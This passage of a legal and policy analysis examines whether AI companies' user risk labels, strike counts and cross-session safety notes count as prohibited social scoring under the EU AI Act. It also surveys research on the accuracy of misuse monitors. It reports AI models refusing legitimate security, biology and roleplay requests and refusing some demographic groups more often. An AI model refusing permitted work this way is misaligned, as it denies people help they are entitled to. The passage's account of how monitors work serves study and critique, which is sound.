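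Genicot argues that the ban should apply only when a score plays a "decisive" role, which is a higher threshold than the Commission's. The two tests would give different answers if a reviewer weighed a risk label along with four other facts and would probably have reached the same result without it. The label might then be important without being decisive. The ban itself says only "leading to", so a court could adopt either test.

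Human review can also be unfavourable treatment. The European Commission gives the example of people whom a scoring system singles out for extra inspections on suspicion of fraud. By the same reasoning, a user whose private conversations go to a human reviewer because of a flag is already treated worse than other users, even if the reviewer quickly closes the case. If the monitor alone selected that user, the company cannot argue that a human made the decision to review them, though it can still argue that the review was justified.

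The European Commission says the prohibition can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another bases its treatment of people on it, in line with the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. An AI company that buys risk labels from a vendor is therefore in much the same position as one that makes its own.

### Six practices against the threshold

**A bare identity check** is outside the ban. Matching a selfie to a passport may involve AI, but it confirms who someone is at one moment. In explaining a different prohibition, the Bundesnetzagentur similarly distinguishes sorting people by their biometric data from verifying their identity. If the company also feeds failed attempts into a risk model, those attempts become data for a score.

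**A filter that assesses a single request** does not produce a social score either. A biologist may trigger Anthropic's biology filter a dozen times a day, but each time the filter is responding to the question just asked, not to anything the company has concluded about the biologist.

A strike count probably meets the threshold, because it is a number that reflects a person's conduct and grows over time. Genicot compares Chinese points schemes with driving licences on which motorists collect or lose points for offences, and a strike count works in much the same way. The ban covers classification by social behaviour and does not require a forecast. This weakens the objection a company could make that strikes record past breaches and predict nothing, although the European Commission does at one point describe social scoring as a matter of probability and prognosis.

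The company could also argue that its strike count isn't AI. That argument holds if staff decide on every strike and a simple program adds them up, but not if a classifier issues the strikes, because the European Commission includes scores created "with the assistance of" an AI system. The exclusion of simple programs has little to do with how much harm they cause. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a rule-based risk profile to choose which students to visit at home to check for grant fraud. Amnesty International Nederland found that the profile discriminated by race and by economic and social status, and says it is still unclear whether the AI Act covers such systems.

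**A cumulative risk label**, like the engineer's, is the plainest case, since weeks of monitored conduct lie behind it.

**A safety note that carries over between conversations** probably meets the threshold too. The timing is less clear because a note may come from a single evening's conversation, which looks like the one-time rating that the Commission would exclude. But when the chatbot reads the note weeks later together with something new, the assessment covers both occasions. More cautious answers can be "unfavourable" treatment even if they are a kindness to someone in distress, because the term doesn't require harm. A novelist who gets guarded replies about a murder scene, for example, is treated worse than one who doesn't.

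**Membership of a trusted tier** may or may not be a social score, depending on who sorts the users and from what data. The tier is a classification, and the European Commission accepts that favouring some people can mean treating the rest less favourably. A model that ranks applicants by a year of account history has scored all of them, including the ones it recommends, but no AI system has scored anyone if an employee reads an application and checks a professional certificate.

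Strike counts, risk labels, some trusted tiers and probably safety notes must therefore be tested against the last condition. This alone does not make them unlawful, any more than it does the scores that insurers use. In one of the European Commission's examples, an insurer's device records that a policyholder keeps speeding, and the insurer raises the premium. The driver is scored on conduct over time and pays more as a result, but the practice is lawful if the increase is proportionate to the risky driving. Fraud checks on customers are also lawful if the company uses relevant data, such as their transactions and history, and responds proportionately.

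### The scores that Europeans already have

If so much counts as a social score, the EU's claim to have banned social scoring may seem odd, because Europeans are already scored on their creditworthiness, driving, performance at work and risk of welfare fraud. Genicot disputed the common view that the ban affects none of these scores and exists only in case an authoritarian government takes power.

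Genicot separates the design of a score from its use. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission distinguished scoring for one defined area from general assessments of a citizen's "moral personality". Genicot finds no such distinction in the definition that the legislators adopted, which fits a bank's credit model as well as it fits any scoring system in China. Nearly any information about a person is a personal characteristic, so it is hard to imagine an AI-based score of an individual that would not qualify.

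A score must then be unlawful because of how it is used. Credit agencies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom designed their scores for lenders, but landlords, employers and car insurers began using them too. If a European employer did the same, Genicot argues, an ordinary credit score could become a prohibited one, whatever its designers had intended. He also stresses that a score with a single, specific purpose can break the law if the treatment is disproportionate, so an AI company could break it even if it profiles users only for safety.

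Genicot's argument is strong on how scores are used but overstated on how they are designed. His summary of the definition omits the words "over a certain period of time", and he does not examine them. These words exclude some AI judgements about people, including most of those that a filter checking single requests could be said to make. He also writes that a score becomes "social" through its use, which is hard to reconcile with his view that almost every AI score already fits the definition of a social score. It is clearer to say that such scores are social from the start and that some become prohibited.

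The Commission's position is close to this. Its guidelines leave credit scoring and fraud detection outside the ban if the data and the treatment meet certain conditions, without placing them outside the definition of social scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum writes in its analysis that the same practice can be lawful in one situation and prohibited in another. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Genicot sent a draft to the Commission team writing the guidelines, and he reports that the guidelines reproduce some of his statements directly.

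The European Commission and Genicot differ mainly in emphasis. The Commission reassures those who follow sector laws, which helps lenders more than AI companies. Genicot thinks people could use the ban in court against common scoring practices, and points out that it has no exceptions for consent, contract or a law that authorises the score.

Neither reading has been tested much. Member states told the Commission in 2025 that they lacked practical experience and concrete cases, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The report dates the start of the enforcement rules for the prohibitions to 2 August 2026, a year later than the Future of Privacy Forum does. By either date, the rules now apply, so an AI company that has assumed its risk labels are not scores should probably prepare a better defence.

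## When does the data or the penalty belong to an unrelated context?

A company can break the social scoring ban by building a risk label from data from an unrelated context, or by letting the label affect an unrelated part of someone's life. Article 5(1)(c) prohibits bad treatment in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected". The water engineer typed questions into a chatbot and lost some of that chatbot's help, so the data and the penalty belong to the same context. If a bank had refused the engineer a mortgage because of those questions, the penalty would have been in an unrelated context.

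An unrelated context is enough on its own, so a company that fails this test cannot defend itself by showing that the penalty was mild, or even that the user really was planning a break-in.

### What has to be unrelated to what

The Act compares the context the data came from with the context in which the person is treated. The European Commission also considers the context of the scoring. It says that, for the test to be met, the data must come from a context unrelated to the scoring, and the AI system must use it "without an apparent connection" to the purpose of the evaluation or in a way that leads to generalised surveillance. The Commission adds that such uses mostly go against people's reasonable expectations and break data protection law, which limits the reuse of data for new purposes.

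The Act's wording and the Commission's version can give different answers. Suppose an AI company scores people only on their conversations with its chatbot, then turns down a job applicant because of the score. The Act's wording covers this, because the data came from a chat and the treatment happened in hiring. The Commission's version, read literally, might not cover it, because the data and the scoring come from the same setting. The Commission is very unlikely to intend that result, since it condemns a system in which social media activity affects job opportunities and expects companies to process only data related to "the social context in which the score is used". In any case, a court would start from the Act's wording.

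The Commission's version can also be more lenient than the Act's. For example, it considers it lawful to use data from refugee camps, such as whether residents followed the rules, to decide on their resettlement or employment. A camp and a workplace are very different settings, but the Commission accepts the practice because it considers the data relevant to the decision. AI companies would welcome that approach, since they often want data from outside the chat, but a court could decide that only the settings matter under the Act.

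### What made the data unrelated

In the Commission's tax example, a national authority runs an AI tool over every taxpayer's return to choose some for closer inspection. The tool uses relevant data, such as income, property and cars, but also taxpayers' social habits and internet connections. The Commission treats the practice as prohibited even though most of the data is relevant and the immediate consequence is only an inspection. So a company can't make up for a little unrelated data in a score by also using a lot of relevant data.

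In the welfare example, an agency estimates how likely people are to cheat on household allowances. It uses unrelated data, including a spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, behaviour on social platforms and performance at work. The agency could lawfully have estimated the risk of fraud from information it needed to allocate the benefit.

In the third case, a life insurer gets spending and other financial information from a bank, and an AI system uses it to recommend refusing customers or charging them more. The Commission regards the information as unrelated to whether someone is eligible for life insurance. An actuary might object that some of it is related, because spending on cigarettes predicts early death fairly well.

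The Commission does not ask in any of these cases whether the data predicted anything. Predictive power would be a poor test because an AI system with enough records can find a correlation between almost any two facts about people, so hardly any data would count as unrelated. An "apparent" connection is better understood as one that the company could explain to the person concerned without relying on the correlation.

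The same bank records might be suitable for detecting card fraud. The Commission lets fraud checks use transactions, past history, metadata from the service, and other factors from "sources that are objectively relevant". That last phrase allows some outside data. It also means that nobody can classify data as related or unrelated without knowing what the company wants it for.

### Contextual integrity

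The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, developed two decades before the ban, explains why the setting matters. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that people who gather or share information should respect the norms of the context it belongs to. These norms cover what information is appropriate there and how it may be shared. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives the example of a physician who may describe a patient's symptoms or family history to other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but may not give them the patient's name.

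On this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on more than whether the information is private or public. The lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* list five factors: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The AI company's safety team receives the engineer's questions so that it can protect the service. If the team forwarded them to the engineer's employer, the recipient and the terms would change, even though the information would be the same.

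Nissenbaum built on the "spheres of justice" of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that each area of life has its own standards for distributing its goods. Money may buy a car, for instance, but should not buy a court verdict. Walzer's idea explains why the ban covers penalties as well as data. People who misbehave in one area may lose something there, but they should not lose opportunities in other areas because of it.

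Contextual integrity works best where people already agree on the norms. Nissenbaum names voting stations, courtrooms and church services as contexts with very detailed rules, in a passage that the university network Internet2 quotes from her later book. A general-purpose chatbot has hardly any such rules. One person may use it to draft a tender, ask about a lump and discuss a divorce on the same day. If we compare the chatbot to a doctor, the safety team should see very little of this. If we compare it to office software, the team might see much more. The theory doesn't settle which comparison to use, so a regulator still has to decide. This gap is partly by design, since Nissenbaum's aim in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* is more to justify privacy norms than to lay down explicit rules.

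### Several contexts in one chatbot

Prompts from the same service are the safest data a company can use, but they are not automatically safe. The Act refers to "social contexts", not services or accounts, so a company can move data from one context to another within a single app.

Suppose the engineer had also told the chatbot about a drinking problem, and the monitor raised the account's cyber risk rating because of it. The company could argue that the user deals with a single service and that a dangerous plan can span several topics. A person may reveal a motive in an intimate conversation and ask about the method in a technical one, which is why OpenAI's safety summaries carry information between chats. The engineer could reply that people tell a chatbot about a drinking problem to get help with it. The Commission lists addiction among the data with no apparent connection to a labour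 agency's decision about supporting an unemployed person, and addiction has even less to do with breaking into a water plant.

The engineer has the better argument here, but the company would have the better one if the private conversation had contained a threat against the plant. A threat is relevant to the danger wherever the user wrote it. Asking whether information is relevant to a particular risk settles some cases that contextual integrity leaves open. It also gives a company a reason to keep separate ratings for separate dangers, because a single "trust" score would let a quarrel with a neighbour reduce someone's access to biology tools.

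A penalty can also cross contexts within a single service. An employee might use a work account to vent about an ex-partner, trigger a flag and lose a tool needed for the job. The AI company would say that it restricted the account where the conduct took place, but the employee would see a penalty at work for private talk. The company avoids most of this problem if it can restrict only the kind of conversation that caused concern.

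### Payment records, devices and other products

Payment and device data usually come from running the service, and they resemble the transaction data and metadata that the Commission accepts in fraud checks. Paying with a stolen card or running forty accounts from one laptop is clearly relevant to abuse. But the Commission treats having an internet connection as unrelated data when a welfare agency uses it to predict fraud. A model that rated people as less trustworthy because they had cheap phones or prepaid cards would similarly be inferring their character from their circumstances.

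Technical data can also seem too meaningless to belong to any context. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses bare GPS coordinates, which escape the theory's norms for this reason. They become meaningful once software uses them to infer that the user spends every Friday at a mosque or every Tuesday at a clinic. A company should therefore apply the test to what its model infers as well as to the data it collects.

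Data from another product of the same company is harder to justify. Common ownership does not make two services one social context, and the user may not even know that the same company runs both. Still, if the company also runs an email service and notices an account sending malicious files that its chatbot helped to write, it would be strange to forbid its two security teams to share that information. Evidence of an attack has an apparent connection to cyber misuse, whereas the user's film choices or private correspondence in general do not.

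### Public posts and purchased records

A user's choice to show a post to everyone does not settle what a company may use it for. This applies even to posts that would be the best evidence available, such as an announcement that the writer will shut down a named plant tomorrow. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of Nissenbaum's theory, acknowledges that the theory can explain how people keep privacy interests even in public. The Commission likewise includes behaviour on social platforms among the unrelated data in its welfare example.

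The scale of the search also matters. Looking up one account after a credible threat is an investigation with a clear purpose, while running every customer's posts through a classifier looks much more like the generalised surveillance the Commission describes, even if both would have found the same threat.

Data brokers, who collect and sell personal records from many sources, pose the greatest difficulty. They can help with narrow checks. For example, a purchased business listing might confirm an applicant's claim to run a security firm when they apply for trusted access. But buying a profile of someone's purchases, debts and interests to estimate whether they will misuse a chatbot is close to what the life insurer did. An AI company could not argue that it "collected" the data in its own context by buying it, because the test under the Act is where the data *originally* arose. Brokers often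 combine so many sources that the buyer can't trace the data to its origin, and the buyer will then struggle to show that it came from a related context.

### Nationality and location

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both inside and outside the United States. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that applying a nationality rule selectively was impractical on a shared cloud service. The government later lifted the controls, and access began returning on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s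 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

The episode gave companies a reason to find out their users' nationalities. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls for this. Like a bare identity check, a rule that grants or denies access to a model based only on the nationality in a user's passport probably isn't social scoring. The concern arises when a company adds the nationality data it holds to a risk model.

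A user's nationality shows nothing about what they have done, and nearly everyone who shares it is harmless. In favour of adding it, a company could point out that some hacking groups work for particular states and that the company has seen attacks from those countries. The welfare example counts against the company, since the Commission rejected a spouse's nationality as a sign of fraud. The company might distinguish that case by arguing that a user's own nationality is more closely connected to state-backed hacking than a spouse's is to benefit fraud. That argument would be hard to win if the label affected users who had done nothing suspicious. A US order would not necessarily help in Europe either, because Recital 31 protects evaluations that accord with "Union and national law", which presumably means the law of member states.

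Using location data is easier to defend for some purposes than for others. If someone logs in to an account from Lyon and, ten minutes later, someone logs in from Toronto, the password may have been stolen, and asking for a second proof of identity protects the user. Lowering a user's trust rating because they live in a certain district or country is not based on anything that happened on the account. It may also indirectly use nationality or ethnic origin without recording either.

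### Following the score outward

Even a label built entirely from suitable data can become unlawful when the company finds another use for it.

A car insurer can justify charging dangerous drivers more because they are more likely to have accidents that it would have to pay for. An AI company might similarly charge a business more if the business's use of security tools needed constant human review. It would have no such justification for charging a user more because their conversations revealed desperation. The Commission accepts that a shopping site may offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, as long as everyone else keeps the standard process.

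The Commission considers advertising lawful if it relies on relevant data such as preferences, complies with other EU law and avoids results like "exploitative and unfair differential pricing". An advert for a training course, chosen because the engineer is interested in industrial controllers, would rely on a preference and do the engineer no harm. But if the company stopped showing adverts for jobs or flats to users flagged for suspected hacking, it would be using a safety judgement, not a preference, to narrow their choices in work and housing.

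In hiring, whether past misuse is related to the decision depends on the job. Someone who tried to break into an AI company's systems may be a poor choice to guard them, and the company could cite the refugee camp example to argue that relevant conduct may count in an employment decision. The same attempt is unrelated to a job as a cook or an accountant. A vague label such as "possible cyber risk" is weak support for rejecting an applicant for any of these jobs, because it does not record what the person did.

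The company might also extend a restriction to its other services. Blocking a known attacker from both a chatbot and a coding tool addresses the same danger, but locking the person's email or photo archive usually doesn't. If other websites rely on the same login, the restriction could also disrupt the person's banking or medical appointments. Whether losing a whole account is too harsh is a separate question of proportionality.

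Selling the label to third parties carries the most legal risk, because the seller loses control over the context. A landlord or insurer that buys a "misuse score" will probably use it to make rental or insurance decisions. The seller could require buyers by contract to use the score only to prevent the same type of misuse, but the ban covers scores capable of leading to prohibited treatment, so a regulator would also ask whether the contract works in practice.

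### How Lantern shares warnings

Companies can also share warnings without selling anything. Lantern, a programme that the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets technology and financial companies warn each other about child sexual exploitation. By the end of 2025 it had 31 members, three of them financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

A company that finds exploitation on its platform first acts under its own rules. It may then upload a "signal" to Lantern. A signal can be, for example, a web address, the digital fingerprint of an image, a keyword or AI prompt, or information about an account. Someone must review the material manually before the upload, and the company labels it with at least one tag from a shared list. Other members compare the signal with activity on their own services. Lantern does not enforce anything automatically.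 Members must investigate for themselves and may act only if they find a breach of their own policies.

Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, of which only 6,941 were account information. Most of the rest were web addresses and image fingerprints, which identify material rather than people. Companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts as a result, in addition to the original company's action. The figure for 2024 was 102,082, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Reporting is voluntary and companies have changed how they track results, so the fall does not necessarily mean that there was less abuse or that Lantern worked less well.

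A warning can pass from a social network to a payment service without obviously breaking the unrelated-context rule. Meta investigated a man who was sharing abuse material and appeared to be paying for access to children, and it sent signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of such material, then closed the accounts and banned the users. The signals were relevant to Block because the suspected offence involved payments, and Block had its own transactions to examine. If Block had closed an account merely because Meta had banned the customer, it would have imposed a financial penalty for conduct on a social network.

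The Tech Coalition evidently saw the danger of bringing in banks. It commissioned a human rights review from the consultancy BSR, which started from the principle that access to financial services helps people exercise other rights. Lantern also requires companies to take extra care to verify the basis for sharing signals about children who appear to be perpetrators, and the Coalition helps them restrict each signal to the company directly concerned.

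According to BSR's earlier assessment of the programme, members do not accept direct contributions to the database from governments, and must disclose within 14 days any government request or attempt to gain access. BSR also warned that legal frameworks could pressure companies to act on every signal, which might lead some to do so automatically. That would remove the independent investigation on which much of the defence of Lantern depends.

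Mistakes could be hard to undo. A company can delete only the signals it uploaded. If a user wins an appeal at the first company, that company can withdraw its signal, but an account closed by another company stays closed unless that company reverses its own decision. Outsiders can't tell how often mistakes happen. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, but for reasons that include retention limits, and the Tech Coalition's 2025 report doesn't give the number of people whom members wrongly flagged or later reinstated.

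### Threat-sharing between AI companies

AI developers have a newer arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the scheme as narrow and intended for key risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

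Most of this information need not identify any user. A company can describe a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, without saying who invented it. But the examples of threats include "potential threat actors", meaning people or groups who may be behind an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information in all three categories, and announced plans to test sharing with AI companies outside the Forum. It gave no figures on individuals or accounts and no rules for correcting a mistaken warning, so outsiders know far less about this scheme than about Lantern.

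OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum for a commercial purpose, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They use it to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone extracts a model's answers to build a competing one. The companies can reasonably say that the conduct and the penalty both concern AI services. That argument would be fairly strong if they shared suspicious patterns of queries, but much weaker if they treated Chinese nationality as part of the pattern.

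Companies share information outside the Forum too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by spyware vendors, fraudsters and suspected state-backed groups, and says the company passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans in August 2026 for a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

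### When a warning becomes a blacklist

If one AI company bans a user for developing a weapon, the user can open an account with a competitor the same day. Unless the competitor relies on the first company's ban, it has to discover the danger itself. The two contexts seem related because both companies offer the same kind of service and face the same risk.

However, a ban is a conclusion that another company reached under its own rules. AI companies' terms differ considerably, especially for security researchers, so one company may ban conduct that another permits. A competitor that receives only a name and the word "banned" can't tell whether the user built malware, shared a password or lost an appeal on a technicality. Without the reason, it can't show that the data is related to its own purpose.

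A shared signal starts to become a general blacklist when recipients act on the verdict without looking at the evidence. It becomes more like one when organisations with other purposes join the exchange, or when the categories expand from a defined danger to untrustworthy people in general. The Dutch tax authority's fraud list, the FSV, had several of these faults. It recorded signals from the authority's own systems, other public bodies and third parties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority found that this processing had no legal basis and that its purpose was insufficiently defined. The findings rested on data protection law, not the AI Act, but an exchange of AI risk labels could easily develop the same problems.

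Suppose the engineer's AI company shared the label "possible cyber risk" with every major competitor, and each of them stopped helping the engineer with security code without checking the label. The first branch of the ban might not apply, even though no major AI company would help, because the engineer's questions and all the restrictions concern the same work on the same kind of service. The first branch would apply much more clearly if a payment company or a recruiter also received the label and used it. If only AI companies used the label, the engineer would probably have to argue that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate.

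## How reliably can harmful intent be inferred across sessions?

Whether it was unjustified for the water engineer to lose help with security code depends largely on how often a label like "possible cyber risk" is right. AI companies publish little about their errors, and most researchers test detectors on artificial conversations. The evidence so far suggests that a detector catches more misuse if it considers a user's whole history. But most of the people it flags may still be harmless, because serious misuse is rare.

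### Why companies look beyond single requests

A single request often doesn't show why someone is making it, so when OpenAI created trusted access, it considered who was asking. The company admitted that earlier restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work".

Other risks become visible only over time, for example when a user who has written about hurting a former colleague later asks about an office car park. Someone can also split a harmful task across many conversations so that each one looks harmless.

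A longer history can also clear a user, such as a novelist whose violent scene follows forty chapters of the same book, but a monitor that keeps only the suspicious parts would lose that context.

### OpenAI's tests of safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI published results from internal tests of its safety summaries, short notes that ChatGPT can draw on in later conversations. The company measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations, which were chosen to be difficult and in which the danger became clear only gradually.

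When the warning signs were in separate conversations, the performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. When everything happened within one long conversation, it improved by 16% in cases of harm to others and by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI did not publish the scores before and after the change, or the number of test scenarios. If the 52% is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 60% to 91% of cases, or from 10% to 15%.

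The company also assessed the notes themselves. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality, so they were nearly always about the right subject but less reliably accurate. The factuality average could mean that most notes contain a small slip, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth gets the lowest score, 1, which would be much worse for the users whose notes are wrong.

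The most important omission is the false-positive rate among ordinary users. Conversations designed to be dangerous can't show how often the system writes a worrying summary about someone harmless. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries in everyday chats. This suggests that the summaries don't make ChatGPT worse in general, but an average over everyday chats would hardly change if one user in a thousand received guarded answers because of a mistaken summary.

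### What researchers have found

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much combining a user's sessions improves the detection of harmful intent. Its 336 scenarios were balanced between harmful and harmless, and drew on real ChatGPT conversations for harmless material. A detector that analyzed each session separately found 44.6% of the harmful cases, while one that combined each user's sessions found 75.0%. If exactly half the scenarios were harmless, the published scores imply that the first detector wrongly flagged about 3 of 168 harmless users and the second about 6. These counts are too small to give a precise false-positive rate.

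The better detector in this experiment recorded what the AI model had produced for each user and compared it with experts' lists of what particular attacks require. It did not try to infer intent. Isak and Dressman distrust stated intentions because anyone can claim to be a student doing a class project. Their approach avoids that problem, but it shows only what a user could do. A trainer who builds mock phishing emails to teach office staff may collect much the same material as a fraudster, so a company using the detector still has to guess what the user wants to do.

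Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, also tested user-level detection. They simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests and gave an AI model the most suspicious ones to assess together. For the stronger of two models, this raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.86, measured as the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). False positives could still rise sharply when harmful requests were a small part of a user's history.

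Concealed intentions are harder to detect. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) studied malicious AI agents on a social network for agents. Most methods that used only the agents' posts found about half of the malicious agents and wrongly flagged between 5% and 10% of the harmless ones. Questioning the agents found 60% of the malicious ones, compared with 50% for a simple reading of their posts, when both methods wrongly flagged about 5.5% of harmless agents. People may not behave like AI agents, but the result suggests that an AI company might learn more by asking the engineer about the controllers than by analysing another month of chats.

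False-positive rates also depend heavily on how researchers set up a detector. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several detectors on about 1,000 ordinary conversations and reported false-positive rates from 0% to 20%. One detector's rate rose from 11.6% to 20.0% only because the researchers set its threshold using a reworded version of the same benchmark. They also removed conversations containing known unsafe keywords, which probably excluded many of the harmless conversations that look most dangerous.

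*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest monitors, which reads an AI model's internal activity as the model processes each word or part of a word. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that reads only the text. The researchers set it to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations, so 5% is not an estimate of how often it would flag ordinary users.

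The 93.1% also leaves out the hardest cases, in a field where Alfano and colleagues call the boundary between defence and attack "often highly nuanced". An AI judge labelled the passages, and the monitor's score covers only those for which the judge's answers to a series of policy questions all pointed to the same label. The score also measures detection within a single conversation, not across weeks of conversations.

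The best figure from real use is much lower. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a two-stage filter refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage, so the first can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

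That rate is per query, so a user's chance of being wrongly refused at least once grows with use. If errors occurred at random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless queries would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.9995^1000). But errors probably cluster among people who keep asking about sensitive subjects. A company that counts every refusal as a strike could therefore build a long record against a user who has done nothing wrong.

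### Why most flagged users could be harmless

Even a very accurate detector will be wrong about most of the people it flags if the behaviour it looks for is rare enough.

Suppose an AI company has 10 million users, of whom 100 intend serious misuse. Its detector catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 95 users who intend serious misuse and about 10,000 who don't, so about 0.9% of flagged users intend serious misuse.

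The company's staff then review every flag. They keep 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones. That leaves about 86 dangerous users and 100 harmless ones, so just under half of the users still flagged are dangerous.

| Stage (hypothetical) | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
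| Still flagged after review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

Review improves the result so much only because the example assumes that reviewers catch 99% of the wrong flags. If they caught 90%, about 1,000 harmless users would still be flagged, and only 8% of flagged users would be dangerous. Reviewers who tend to trust the software would catch even fewer. For half of the flagged users to be dangerous without any review, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless user in 105,000.

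Specific evidence is more useful than a general risk score because it lets a company compare the engineer with the few users who ask how to get past an industrial controller's login, rather than with all 10 million. Attackers may be far more common in that group, but water engineers, equipment suppliers and security testers are too. The company would need to know how many of each there are, and it usually doesn't.

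The proportion of users who are misusing a system also depends on what the company counts as misuse. Spam and password sharing are much more common than plans to attack a water plant, so a detector for them with the same error rate could be right about most of the users it flags. A company should therefore not treat its success at catching spammers as evidence that it can identify attackers.

Weak signals of abuse sometimes become reliable when combined. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), one weak signal alone would have produced more than 20,000 alerts about users in a single day, only 16% of them correct. When flags were instead based on groups of suspicious users connected to the same drivers, more than 91% were correct. This worked because organised abusers leave links to one another. A single person using a chatbot may leave no such links, so this method may not distinguish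 an attacker from an engineer.

### Who is likely to be wrongly flagged

An average error rate understates the risk for people whose ordinary activities look suspicious. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested this with 76 harmless conversations that opened the way scams often do, such as with a message to a wrong number or an alert from a bank. The detector wrongly flagged 5 of them (6.6%), though the true rate could plausibly be from 2.8% to 14.5%. The five included two of the ten wrong-number conversations.

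The evidence is strongest for security professionals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three AI models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, including 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack).

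The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission more often when asking for sensitive things, which could explain some of the gap. But when the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the explanations themselves seem to have made refusal more likely. An honest engineer who wrote "I work for the water company" might have had the same problem. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to get around safeguards.

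These results concern refusals of single requests, not labels on accounts, and newer models may do better. The companies still expect mistakes. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* repeats an earlier warning that its monitoring may affect legitimate security work. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, it said a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so mistakes affect ordinary programmers too.

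**Novelists and people who enjoy roleplay** also risk being wrongly flagged. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a system that looks for phrases suggesting an attempt to manipulate a chatbot over the course of a conversation. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, or 1.2%. The mistakes came from roleplay, creative writing that involved authority figures, and discussions of what AI can do. They show that software can mistake a character's words for the writer's own aims. But the system wasn't looking for plans to hurt people, so the test doesn't measure how often a murder scene would be flagged for violence.

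There is much less evidence about **people in distress**. OpenAI acknowledges that people bring fear and anger to ChatGPT, and that the line between harmless and harmful uses can be subtle. Someone who writes "I could kill him" after a divorce hearing may be expressing pain, and a system that screens for harm to others could easily mistake this for a threat. OpenAI has not published how often such mistakes happen, and none of the research above measured it.

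Before the August 2026 update, patients and students apparently had similar trouble with Anthropic's biology filter when they asked about lab results, symptoms or coursework.

Models can also react to who a user seems to be. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) analysed more than 24,000 responses from two small open models. The task stayed the same, but some prompts stated that the user was Black, Singaporean or White, and others used African American English or Singaporean English without mentioning identity. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals, while using dialect reduced them almost to zero. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with AI help rather than collecting them from native speakers, so real speech might produce different results.

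*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) likewise found that some models refused more requests on certain tasks when the supposed user was Black, Muslim or transgender. Neither study tested a monitor that labels accounts, but an AI company that uses a language model to judge intent still has reason to check whether the model's mistakes affect some groups more than others, and shouldn't assume it knows the direction of the bias.

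### What accuracy means for the ban

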